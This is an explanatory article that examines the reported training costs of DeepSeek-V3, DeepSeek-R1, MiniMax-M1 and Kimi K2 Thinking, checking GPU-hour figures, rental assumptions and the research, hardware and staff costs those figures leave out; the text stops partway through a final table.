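# Self-reported training costs of Chinese frontier AI models and what they omit

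## The cost of a final training run, as reported for DeepSeek-V3

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training one can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and companies rarely publish the cost. Between December 2024 and November 2025, strikingly low training costs were reported for four models from Chinese developers. Three of the figures came from the developers themselves. The fourth, for Kimi K2 Thinking, came from an anonymous source, and the chief executive of Moonshot AI, which developed the model, said it was not official.

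| Model | Date of figure | Amount | Who gave it | Stage covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | $5.576 million | DeepSeek | Pre-training, context extension and post-training |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | $534,700 | MiniMax | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-R1 | September 2025 | $294,000 | DeepSeek | Reasoning training on top of DeepSeek-V3's base model |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | $4.6 million | Anonymous source | Unclear |

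The reported costs cover different stages of training. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, a model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens, which produces the base model. Post-training then shapes the base model's behaviour through fine-tuning on example answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training shifts it towards those that score well. The figures for MiniMax-M1 and DeepSeek-R1 exclude pre-training. DeepSeek-V3's is the only one known to cover training from an untrained network to a finished model, and DeepSeek published enough about the run for outsiders to check the figure.

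### How DeepSeek reached $5.576 million

Developers measure training in GPU-hours, each equal to one graphics processor (GPU) running for one hour. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs. The H800 is NVIDIA's China-market version of its H100 chip, with the same computing power for this kind of work but slower links between chips. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the cost into three items, all calculated at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

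| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and each trillion took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster. Multiplying the token count by the GPU-hours per trillion gives exactly the reported pre-training total of 2,664,000 GPU-hours, about 54 days on the cluster. Because the match is exact, DeepSeek probably calculated the total from the cluster's steady speed instead of a log of hours. If so, the total excludes time lost to broken hardware. The company reports that it never had to roll the model back to an earlier state, which would have meant paying to train on some tokens twice.

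Context extension trained the model to handle inputs of 32,000 tokens and then 128,000, up from a maximum of 4,000 in pre-training. Going by DeepSeek's batch sizes, this stage processed roughly 125 billion tokens, under 1% of the pre-training total. It still took 4% of all the GPU hours, because the model relates each token to all the tokens before it, so longer sequences require more computation per token.

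The reported cost is a rental-equivalent cost, calculated by multiplying GPU-hours by a market rent per hour, even though DeepSeek ran the job on its own cluster.

The reported total is the number of GPU hours multiplied by a price of $2 per hour. The number of hours is plausible, and several checks support it, but the price is an assumption. The total does not cover the full cost of developing the model, and DeepSeek never said it did.

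### Whether the hours are plausible

After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, some commentators suspected the company of understating its training costs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, checked this by calculating how much computation the pre-training run needed.

Training computation is measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) and is roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the network's adjustable numbers. For each token, the computer performs about 2 operations (a multiplication and an addition) per active parameter to make a prediction, and about 4 more to work out how the parameter should change.

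The word "active" matters because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to only 8 of them, plus one shared expert that every token passes through. V3 has 671 billion parameters in all but uses only 37 billion on any one token. The sum is therefore:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This comes to about 340 trillion operations per second on each chip over 2.664 million GPU-hours. Epoch AI took the H800's peak to be 1,500 trillion per second in FP8, the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek used for most of the heavy arithmetic. By that figure, the run's utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that it achieved, was about 23%.

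Underreporting GPU hours to hide costs would make utilisation look implausibly high, but the reported hours imply a utilisation of 23%, which is on the low side. Epoch AI therefore judged the hours "if anything high" for a model of this design, and thought the real puzzle was why the run had cost so much.

Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek used the PCIe version of the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from DeepSeek's own engineers, describes a cluster of the SXM version, which has a peak about a third higher. Correcting the assumption strengthens the point. The paper reports a utilisation of 39%, measured against the chip's peak in a 16-bit format. Against the FP8 peak, which is twice as high, utilisation is about 19%. Neither peak is an exact basis for the calculation, because DeepSeek kept some operations in 16-bit precision. The paper also counts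 about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule of thumb, which ignores the work of relating tokens to one another.

Traffic between experts accounts for much of the lost speed. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 GPUs in 8 machines, so nearly every token has to travel to other chips and back at every such layer, and the processors sit idle if the data arrives late. In Epoch AI's rough estimate, each token is a list of 7,168 numbers, at 2 bytes per number. Sending that list to 8 experts in each of 58 layers, for 14.8 trillion tokens, moves about 10²⁰ bytes. At 50 gigabytes per second for each GPU, this takes more than 11 days, which covers only sending the data to the experts while the model makes its predictions. Epoch AI reckons that collecting and combining the experts' results multiplies that time by a few times, and the pass that corrects the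 parameters then doubles it, so the traffic alone could easily take longer than the 55 days of the whole run.

By their own account, DeepSeek's engineers found that communication would take about as long as computation, so they scheduled the work to let each chip compute on one batch of tokens while it moved another. To reduce the traffic, they restricted each token to experts on at most four machines and sent tokens out in 8-bit form, which halves the outgoing volume. Handling the traffic still occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, leaving them unavailable for the model's arithmetic. The H800 is an export version of the H100, and its slower links within a machine added to the communication time. Zhao and colleagues explain that these links run at 400 gigabytes per second, against 900 on the H100.

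Arithmetic of this kind shows what the hardware could do in principle. NVIDIA has also measured its speed in practice, and those measurements don't rely on DeepSeek's claims. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports that V3's architecture ran at 1,412 tokens per second per GPU on 1,024 H100s. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 2.9 million GPU-hours. An earlier benchmark, on NVIDIA's *Performance* pages for its training software, reached 1,297 tokens per second per GPU, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours.

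Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 tokens per second per GPU. That is 9% faster than NVIDIA later managed on a version of the chip with faster links. This tempers Epoch AI's verdict, because DeepSeek's reported hours look high compared with the chip's theoretical peak but slightly low compared with a real run. NVIDIA's benchmarks also slightly overstate the hardware's speed, because NVIDIA forced the tokens to spread evenly over the experts. On the other hand, NVIDIA calls its result a snapshot and not a limit, and careful tuning could well account for the 9%. If DeepSeek did understate its pre-training hours, these measurements are compatible with a shortfall of perhaps a fifth, but not with a figure several times too small.

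In *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, Press (2025) estimated DeepSeek-V3's training computation by putting the model's dimensions into a standard formula. The result was 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 2.5 million GPU-hours on chips running at 300 trillion operations per second. Press considered the agreement with DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours remarkably good.

Some of that agreement is luck, because two of Press's choices partly cancel out. Press counts a multiplication and its accompanying addition as one operation instead of the usual two, which halves the total. Press also assumes that most of the training used sequences of 32,000 tokens, when DeepSeek used 4,000, which raises the total. With both choices changed, the formula gives about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in line with Zhao and colleagues' count of 250 billion FLOP per token. At the speed Press assumed, that would take about 3.4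 million GPU hours, which is still close enough to the reported figure to rule out a wild understatement, but the check is looser than it first appears.

The number of GPU-hours needed also depends on the chip, and these comparisons cover only H800s and H100s. For the newer GB300, a 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *Performance* lists 6,288 tokens per second on the same architecture, which would cut pre-training to about 650,000 GPU-hours.

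### What $2 an hour pays for

Each hour of rent has to cover a share of the GPU's purchase price, plus electricity and other running costs, and the owner wants a profit on top. Press estimates that a GPU costs $10,000 a year, nearly all of it for the hardware, or about $1.14 for every hour of the year. Full operating costs would add another 50% to 100%, bringing the total to between $1.70 and $2.30 an hour before any profit. DeepSeek's $2 falls within that range.

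Actual rents move around for reasons that have nothing to do with these costs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks one-year contracts for the H100, and found that the rent rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Demand for AI services had jumped, and the owners earned a wider margin on chips they already had. These are prices for a different chip in a later period, so they cannot confirm what an H800 would have rented for in China in 2024. They do show how far a rental-equivalent cost can shift while the run itself stays the same:

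| Rent per GPU-hour | Cost of 2.788 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| $1.50 | $4.18 million |
| $1.70 | $4.74 million |
| $2.00 | $5.58 million |
| $2.35 | $6.55 million |
| $3.00 | $8.36 million |

The assumed rental price can double or halve the estimated cost, but over any reasonable range of prices the estimate stays in the single-digit millions of dollars. It covers only the roughly 57 days that V3 occupied the cluster. A developer that buys its chips pays for the whole cluster at the start and then uses it for years of other work, so DeepSeek's spending on hardware is a separate and larger number.

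### What the total leaves out

Directly after giving the total, DeepSeek states that the figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment adds or removes one component of a design to see what difference it makes. The figure therefore covers only the final training run, meaning the run or runs that produced the released model, and leaves out the earlier experiments and failed attempts.

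The same technical report describes some of those experiments in enough detail for a rough estimate of their size. To test a method of predicting two tokens at once, DeepSeek trained two pairs of models with and without it, one pair with 2.4 billion active parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and the other with 20.9 billion on 540 billion tokens. It tested a new way of balancing the load between experts with two more pairs of similar size. By the rule of 6, these eight runs used about 11% as much computation as V3's pre-training. DeepSeek also compared 8-bit with 16-bit training at two scales, on about a trillion tokens each. Including those runs raises the share to nearly a fifth.

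At V3's efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $1 million for the experiments that made it into the report. This is a lower bound, because ideas that failed would have used GPU-hours too. Zhao and colleagues describe a routine in which every new technique goes through extensive trials on small models, then a little tuning at large scale, before it joins the single full run.

Post-training is the smallest item in the reported cost. It took 5,000 GPU-hours, which the full cluster could complete in under two and a half hours. One reason it is so small is that other models had already generated much of the training data. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples, and used an internal R1-series model to help produce those for mathematics, code and logic puzzles. R1's answers were accurate but long-winded and badly formatted, so the team trained a separate specialist model for each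 subject on both R1's answers and ordinary ones, had the specialists generate new answers, and kept only the good ones for V3. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the answers for creative writing and simple questions, and human annotators checked them.

V3 gained part of its reasoning ability from the R1 series, but its cost table does not include the cost of training the teacher or the specialist models. The cost later reported for R1 in turn excludes the cost of training V3's base model.

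## Reported costs of reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M1 and Kimi K2 Thinking

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI each made theirs by further training an existing base model, so the "training cost" of such a model can mean the cost of that extra stage alone or of all its training, including the base model's.

### DeepSeek-R1

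DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a paper that gave no training cost. The company reported the cost that September in the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek's longer edition of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks the cost down, again assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

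| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero was a forerunner that DeepSeek trained from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them by comparing the final result with the correct one or by running the code. Training then compared each answer with the others in its group:

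advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, though, and mixed Chinese with English. So DeepSeek went back to V3's base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples and ran reinforcement learning again. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 worked solutions. It then fine-tuned the base model on those and 200,000 other examples, and ran another round of reinforcement learning to produce R1.

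Both models trained on 512 H800s, R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80. Some news reports gave only the 512 chips and 80 hours, which comes to about $82,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. That leaves out $212,000 of the reported cost, mostly for R1-Zero, which took more than two-thirds of the GPU-hours. According to Epoch AI, the readable examples used to train R1 included cleaned-up answers from R1-Zero, so R1 depended on the earlier run.

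The table leaves out some of the work that led to R1. DeepSeek first tried its method on a model with 30 billion parameters, using A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, but reports neither the hours nor the cost of those experiments. The table also has no entry for the annotators who checked examples of the model's reasoning.

The base model, V3, is a far larger omission. Adding its $5.576 million cost brings the total to about $5.9 million, of which reasoning training makes up 5%.

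### Epoch AI's estimate for R1

In January 2025, before DeepSeek had published any cost for R1, Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training had cost about $1 million. That is more than three times the figure DeepSeek later gave. The estimate started from the number of tokens that the model would have had to write during reinforcement learning:

8,000 steps × 65,536 answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion active parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

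Of the 8 FLOP per parameter, 4 are for generating each token and 4 are for learning from it. Generating a token normally takes 2, but V3's design requires extra computation to relate a token to a long text before it. At the 23% utilisation Epoch AI calculated for V3's pre-training, the total is about 500,000 GPU-hours, or $1 million. This covers only the first round of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thought a second round might double the cost and a smaller batch might halve it, so it kept $1 million as its estimate for the whole of R1.

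The number of answers per step was a guess from DeepSeek's earlier work, and Epoch AI called it the biggest source of uncertainty. The settings that DeepSeek later published for R1-Zero were very different:

| | Epoch AI's assumption | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answer length | 4,000 tokens on average | At most 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
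| Utilisation | 23% | Roughly 1% to 3% (inferred) |

Epoch AI assumed a number of answers per step that was 128 times too high. With that number corrected and the true number of steps, its formula gives about 5,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero. DeepSeek reported 101,000, so the chips must have worked far less efficiently than in pre-training. Utilisation was about 1% if the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, and about 3% if they averaged 10,000. Epoch AI had considered a utilisation of 5% and dismissed it as unrealistic. Its estimate was still within a factor of four because overestimating the number of answers offset most of the error from overestimating utilisation.

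The way a model generates text can explain this suspiciously low utilisation. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a long answer takes a long time however many chips are available. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers per round, enough for 16 training steps, so the whole run took 650 rounds. Each GPU had only 16 answers to generate per round, too few to keep its arithmetic units busy, and most of them would already be complete near the end of the round.

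Epoch AI put DeepSeek's speed at around 50 tokens per second for each answer. At that speed, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22. If at least one answer in every round reached the token limit and the other chips waited for it, generating answers would take roughly 143 of the 198 hours. The reported time is therefore plausible for a run with these settings.

### Whether DeepSeek hid R1's computation

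Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* at the end of January that DeepSeek had deliberately omitted this cost. They argued that reinforcement learning on this scale needs a great deal of computation, especially to generate training data, and that publishing the amount would have revealed that DeepSeek had more GPUs than its public account suggested.

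The later disclosure is evidence against this. DeepSeek reported using 512 H800s for R1, a quarter of the 2,048 it had already disclosed for V3, so publishing the same table in January would not have revealed any more H800s. Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU-hours, or about ten hours on those 512 chips. The 800,000 examples that DeepSeek kept contain about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion used in V3's pre-training.

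DeepSeek reported these numbers itself, so they are also open to doubt, but the published settings limit how large the run could have been. If all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's answers had reached the maximum length, the model would have generated about 210 billion tokens, a tenth of what Epoch AI had assumed. DeepSeek could have hidden a much larger run only by falsifying the settings as well as the hours.

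The table does not list failed runs, and the A100 experiments could have been extensive. Patel and colleagues may therefore be right that developing R1 took more computation than the successful runs used. But their specific claim that the cost of those runs would have exposed a hidden stock of chips looks wrong.

### MiniMax-M1

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, published its cost with the model in June 2025. Its paper, *MiniMax-M1* (2025), reports that reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of $534,700. Three weeks is 21 days, so:

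512 GPUs × 21 days × 24 hours ≈ 258,000 GPU-hours

This implies a rent of $2.07 an hour. "Three weeks" is probably rounded, and a run of just under 22 days would bring the rent to exactly $2. Elsewhere the paper calls the run "equivalent to" this rental cost, which leaves open whether MiniMax rented the chips.

M1's reinforcement learning took about 75% more GPU-hours than all the items in R1's table combined, even though MiniMax had designed the model to write long answers with less computation. Seven out of every eight of M1's blocks use lightning attention, which avoids most of the extra work per token that long texts normally require. MiniMax calculates that M1 needs about a quarter of R1's computation to write 100,000 tokens. MiniMax also developed a new training algorithm, CISPO, which matched a rival method in half the steps in a test on a 32-billion-parameter model. M1's answers could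 run to 80,000 tokens, which offset some of these reductions in computation.

These savings apply to the last stage of M1's training. MiniMax started from its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, and continued pre-training it on another 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them from science, mathematics, code, books and reasoning-related text. It then fine-tuned the model on examples of long reasoning before starting the three weeks of reinforcement learning.

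MiniMax gives no cost for the continued pre-training, but V3's reported cost offers a rough guide. M1 has 45.9 billion active parameters, so by the rule of 6:

6 × 45.9 billion × 7.5 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V3's pre-training cost $5.328 million for 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $1.62 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that price, M1's continued pre-training would have cost roughly $3.3 million, about six times the reported cost of its reinforcement learning. The two models have different designs and may have used the chips with different efficiency, so the true cost could be well above or below this estimate, but it would be less than the reinforcement learning cost only if the estimate were more than about six times too high. The estimate excludes the original pre-training of MiniMax-Text-01.

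The $534,700 probably excludes some of the work on reinforcement learning too, since *MiniMax-M1* describes it as the cost of "a full RL run". In earlier attempts, the model's scores did not improve because the software that generated its answers and the software that trained on them assigned slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Engineers checked the network layer by layer, traced the fault to the output layer and fixed it by using more precise numbers there. MiniMax also used computation to prepare the questions. It had a strong reasoning model attempt each mathematics problem ten times, then discarded those that were too easy or that the model never solved.

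Press coverage left out most of this. In the *Fortune* article *China's MiniMax debuts M1 AI model that it says costs 200x less*, Sternlicht (2025) treats the $534,700 as the cost of training M1. The headline compares this cost with that of OpenAI's GPT-4, but the article names "ChatGPT-4o", a later model, and cites industry experts who thought it had likely cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI has not published a training cost for either model. The "nearly 200-fold" difference comes from dividing $100 million by $534,700, which gives 187.

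The $100 million is an estimate for a whole model, while the $534,700 covers only the reinforcement learning stage of MiniMax-M1. Adding roughly $3.3 million for M1's continued pre-training cuts the ratio to about 26, and including the cost of its base model, MiniMax-Text-01, would reduce it further.

### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025 and published no training cost. The reported cost of $4.6 million comes from the American news channel CNBC. *Kimi K2 Thinking* (Willison, 2025), a blog post from the day of the release, quotes CNBC's passage, which attributes the figure to "a source familiar with the matter" and adds that CNBC could not verify it. *Why new model of China's Moonshot AI stirs 'DeepSeek moment' debate* (The Star, 2025) reported that Moonshot did not comment at first and that the low cost had added to the model's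 popularity.

A few days later, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, answered questions on Reddit and said the USD4.6 million figure "is not an official number". Yang added that the cost is hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments", but did not confirm or deny the amount. Lv (2025) reported the exchange for the Chinese news outlet Yicai in *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*.

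It is also unclear which model the source meant. Kimi K2 Thinking is a variant of Kimi K2, which Moonshot had released in July. CNBC gave the $4.6 million as the cost of K2 Thinking, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* repeated it as the cost of "the Kimi K2 model".

The published details of K2 suggest an answer. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training, on the same type of chip that DeepSeek used. The computation is therefore close to V3's:

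6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At V3's cost per FLOP, this comes to about $4.8 million, within 5% of the $4.6 million given by CNBC's anonymous source. The source's figure may therefore cover the pre-training of K2's base model but not the later training that made it a reasoning model. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and neither the source nor Moonshot has said so.

The alternatives are less plausible. If Moonshot had spent the whole sum turning K2 into K2 Thinking, it would have bought about 2.3 million GPU-hours at $2 each, nearly nine times what MiniMax used for M1's reinforcement learning. If the sum covered all training from scratch, Moonshot would have had to pre-train K2 for less than DeepSeek's costs imply and pay for all the later stages with what remained.

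Even pre-training alone would have had to run efficiently to cost only $4.6 million. To finish in 2.3 million GPU-hours, Moonshot would have needed each chip to average about 360 trillion operations per second, slightly more than in V3's run, without using DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic. Moonshot used 8-bit numbers only to store some intermediate results, because its early tests had suggested that computing with them might harm the model.

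On the other hand, Moonshot spread each layer's experts over 16 GPUs, compared with DeepSeek's 64, and it reports that the chips could exchange data without delaying the calculations. A rental price below $2 per GPU-hour would also make the reported figure more plausible. The anonymous source gave neither the GPU-hours nor the rental price, so outsiders can't check the figure as they could check V3's. The close match doesn't prove that the number came from Moonshot's accounts, since anyone with the technical report and DeepSeek's costs could have produced a similar one.

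If the figure does cover only pre-training, it omits a lot of post-training work. For K2, Moonshot built a system in which the model practised using more than 20,000 simulated software tools, while other models simulated users and judged the results. For programming tasks, Moonshot ran real code in over 10,000 isolated environments at once. K2 Thinking then went through more post-training. According to Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, the company adapted the model's experts during this stage to a 4-bit number format that roughly doubles how fast the model generates text.

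The research that Yang mentioned came before all of this. *Kimi K2* describes a series of small training runs to find the best number of experts, and another to decide whether the model could perform well enough with half as many attention heads as V3. Attention heads are the components that relate tokens to one another. Moonshot also trained a model with 9 billion active parameters using an existing training method, and found that some of its internal values grew large enough to threaten the run. It developed and tested a fix before starting on K2. The report gives no GPU-hours for any of these experiments.

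## Hardware, research and staff costs outside the reported figures

Evidence on the costs that the reported figures leave out comes from outside estimates, press reports based on unnamed sources and, for two Chinese companies, stock-market filings. For DeepSeek, the omitted costs are these:

| Cost left out | Evidence on its size |
|---|---|
| Experiments and failed runs | About $1 million for the experiments described in V3's report; no figure for failed runs |
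| Earlier models | V3's total includes nothing for DeepSeek-V2, V2.5 or the internal R1-series model |
| Data | No published cost for collecting, cleaning or annotating it |
| Staff | An outside estimate of about 150 employees in January 2025; no published payroll |
| Chips bought for other uses | Outside estimates from over $500 million to $1.6 billion |
| Serving users | Roughly $39 million for January to July 2026, going by reported profit margins |

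The hardware estimates are by far the largest, and people have often compared them with V3's $5.576 million, even though that figure measures something different.

### SemiAnalysis' estimate of the hardware

According to Patel and colleagues, High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading, bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any American export restrictions, and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. The two companies often share staff and chips.

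In January 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of NVIDIA's Hopper-generation GPUs, which include the H100, the H800 and the H20, a later chip for the Chinese market. DeepSeek and High-Flyer used them for trading, research, training and serving users. Patel and colleagues estimated capital expenditure on the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They were also confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history.

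SemiAnalysis lists about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and says DeepSeek had orders for many more H20s. That leaves about 30,000 of the total of roughly 50,000 chips, presumably H20s, and SemiAnalysis doesn't say how many had arrived. It cites NVIDIA's production of over a million H20s in nine months, which shows that the chips were plentiful but not that DeepSeek had them. It refers readers to its own Accelerator Model for the detail.

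The $500 million and $1.6 billion figures may differ because they cover different chips. Spread over 50,000 GPUs, $1.6 billion averages $32,000 each, including each GPU's share of the server. At that price, the 20,000 H800s and H100s would cost $640 million. The lower figure could therefore be a cautious minimum for the chips in hand, and the higher one could include H20s on order.

In its papers, DeepSeek discloses only the clusters it used for particular jobs, such as the 2,048 H800s for training V3. These figures are consistent with SemiAnalysis' estimate but do little to confirm it.

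### What period the $944 million covers

Patel and colleagues do not say what period the operating cost covers, and later accounts differ. Tom's Hardware describes it as money already spent. The Monexus (2026) calls it an annual cost made up mostly of research salaries and computing for experiments, although Patel and colleagues describe it as the cost of operating the clusters.

Spreading the amount over 50,000 GPUs running around the clock gives:

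| Assumed period | Operating cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| One year | $2.16 |
| Four years | $0.54 |
| Five years | $0.43 |

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning an H100 in July 2026 at $1.17 an hour for a very large cloud company. If the $944 million were annual, operating a GPU would cost nearly twice this later figure for owning one, so it is more likely a total for the several years the chips would be in service.

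DeepSeek's reported finances also suggest that its annual operating cost was well below $944 million. In August 2026, The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* cited two people with knowledge of the company. The Standard's summary of the report gives a net loss of 935 million yuan for 2025. Revenue that year was about 48 million yuan, so total costs were probably a little under 1 billion yuan, or about $137 million, which is roughly a seventh of $944 million. The comparison isn't conclusive, because High-Flyer may have paid for some of the chips that DeepSeek used, and costs in 2025 may have differed from those in 2024.

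According to the same report, as relayed in 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan ($167 million) on AI infrastructure in 2025 and about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in the first seven months of 2026. These amounts include renting servers as well as buying chips. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

By these figures, DeepSeek spent as much in seven months of 2026 as SemiAnalysis had estimated for all the servers DeepSeek could use in January 2025. None of this money paid for V3 or the original R1, which DeepSeek had already released. The reports don't give the number of chips, so they don't show whether the earlier estimate of 50,000 was right.

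### Whether the reported cost excludes capex

Patel and colleagues object that V3's reported cost leaves out the cost of owning the hardware, and The Monexus quotes Patel as saying the figure "excludes capex". This is only partly true, because a market rent includes a share of the chips' purchase price. SemiAnalysis' own *AI Cloud TCO Model* calculates the cost of a GPU-hour from the costs of servers, electricity, data-centre space and capital.

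A rough calculation shows how much hardware the $2 rent already pays for. Suppose each of V3's GPUs cost between $27,000 and $32,000 with its share of the server, where the upper figure is the average implied by SemiAnalysis' estimate. The whole cluster then cost:

2,048 × $27,000 ≈ $55.3 million

2,048 × $32,000 ≈ $65.5 million

V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours occupied the cluster for 56.7 days. If the chips last four years, or 1,461 days, the run used up 3.9% of their working life. Its share of the purchase price, known as depreciation, was:

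$55.3 million × 56.7 ÷ 1,461 ≈ $2.1 million

$65.5 million × 56.7 ÷ 1,461 ≈ $2.5 million

Roughly two-fifths of the reported $5.576 million is therefore already hardware cost. Adding the full price of the cluster to the reported figure counts that part twice and also attributes to V3 the hardware cost of almost four years of other work.

The result depends on how long the chips last. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes three years, because GPUs in data centres often last no longer than that. That would raise V3's depreciation to between $2.9 million and $3.4 million, which is still less than the rent.

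DeepSeek reportedly spent about 11 billion yuan on infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026 but made a net loss of only 715 million yuan, on revenue of 475 million. If it had charged all that spending against income at once, the loss would have exceeded 10 billion yuan, so most of the cost must fall in later periods, as the equipment wears out or the rental contracts run. 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) warns against calculating DeepSeek's loss by comparing revenue with infrastructure spending.

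A better version of the criticism is that V3's reported cost covers only the hours the run used, while an owner also pays for chips when they stand idle. If DeepSeek's cluster were busy for only half of its four years, each hour of use would carry twice the depreciation. V3's share would rise to between $4.3 million and $5.1 million, leaving little of the reported total for electricity and other running costs.

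The reported runs for V3 and R1 took a total of 2.935 million GPU-hours, which 20,000 GPUs could supply in about six days. Over the rest of the year, the fleet that SemiAnalysis described could have run many experiments and also handled High-Flyer's trading, which is unrelated to the cost of a language model. The fleet's size alone does not show how DeepSeek and High-Flyer divided it.

### How much computing goes into final runs

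Better evidence on research costs comes from MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their filings disclosed what they spent on R&D compute, meaning all the computing used to develop models, including experiments, data generation and final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of that spending went into the final runs of released models.

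They took the FLOP count for each model, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × rent per GPU-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Utilisation and rent were uncertain, so Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values, mostly 15% to 35% for pre-training utilisation and $1.50 to $3 an hour for rent. A company pays for a model's development before releasing it, so they matched each spending period with models released one quarter later. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024.

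| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that Denain and Wu could only estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps the research behind them in the total. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its disclosed spending covers fees to outside computing providers but not its own hardware.

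In a separate breakdown of the same filings, Epoch AI puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu's $141 million is supposed to cover those nine months and the quarter before, so both figures can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in that quarter. If the nine-month figure is correct, the four-quarter total was probably higher and the share spent on final runs lower. The Z.ai figures are also hard to reconcile, because $183 million for the first half of 2025 leaves only $33 million for the half-year before it.

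These problems affect the exact percentages more than the main finding. Even at the highest estimate of MiniMax's share, most of the money went on something other than final runs. The $534,700 that MiniMax reported for M1's reinforcement learning was about 0.4% of its R&D compute spending for the period. Adding roughly $3.3 million for M1's continued pre-training brings the share to just under 3%.

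Applying the three companies' shares to DeepSeek gives an idea of what might lie behind the $5.9 million for V3 and R1:

| Final runs as a share of R&D compute | Implied R&D compute |
|---|---|
| 22.6%, as at MiniMax | $26 million |
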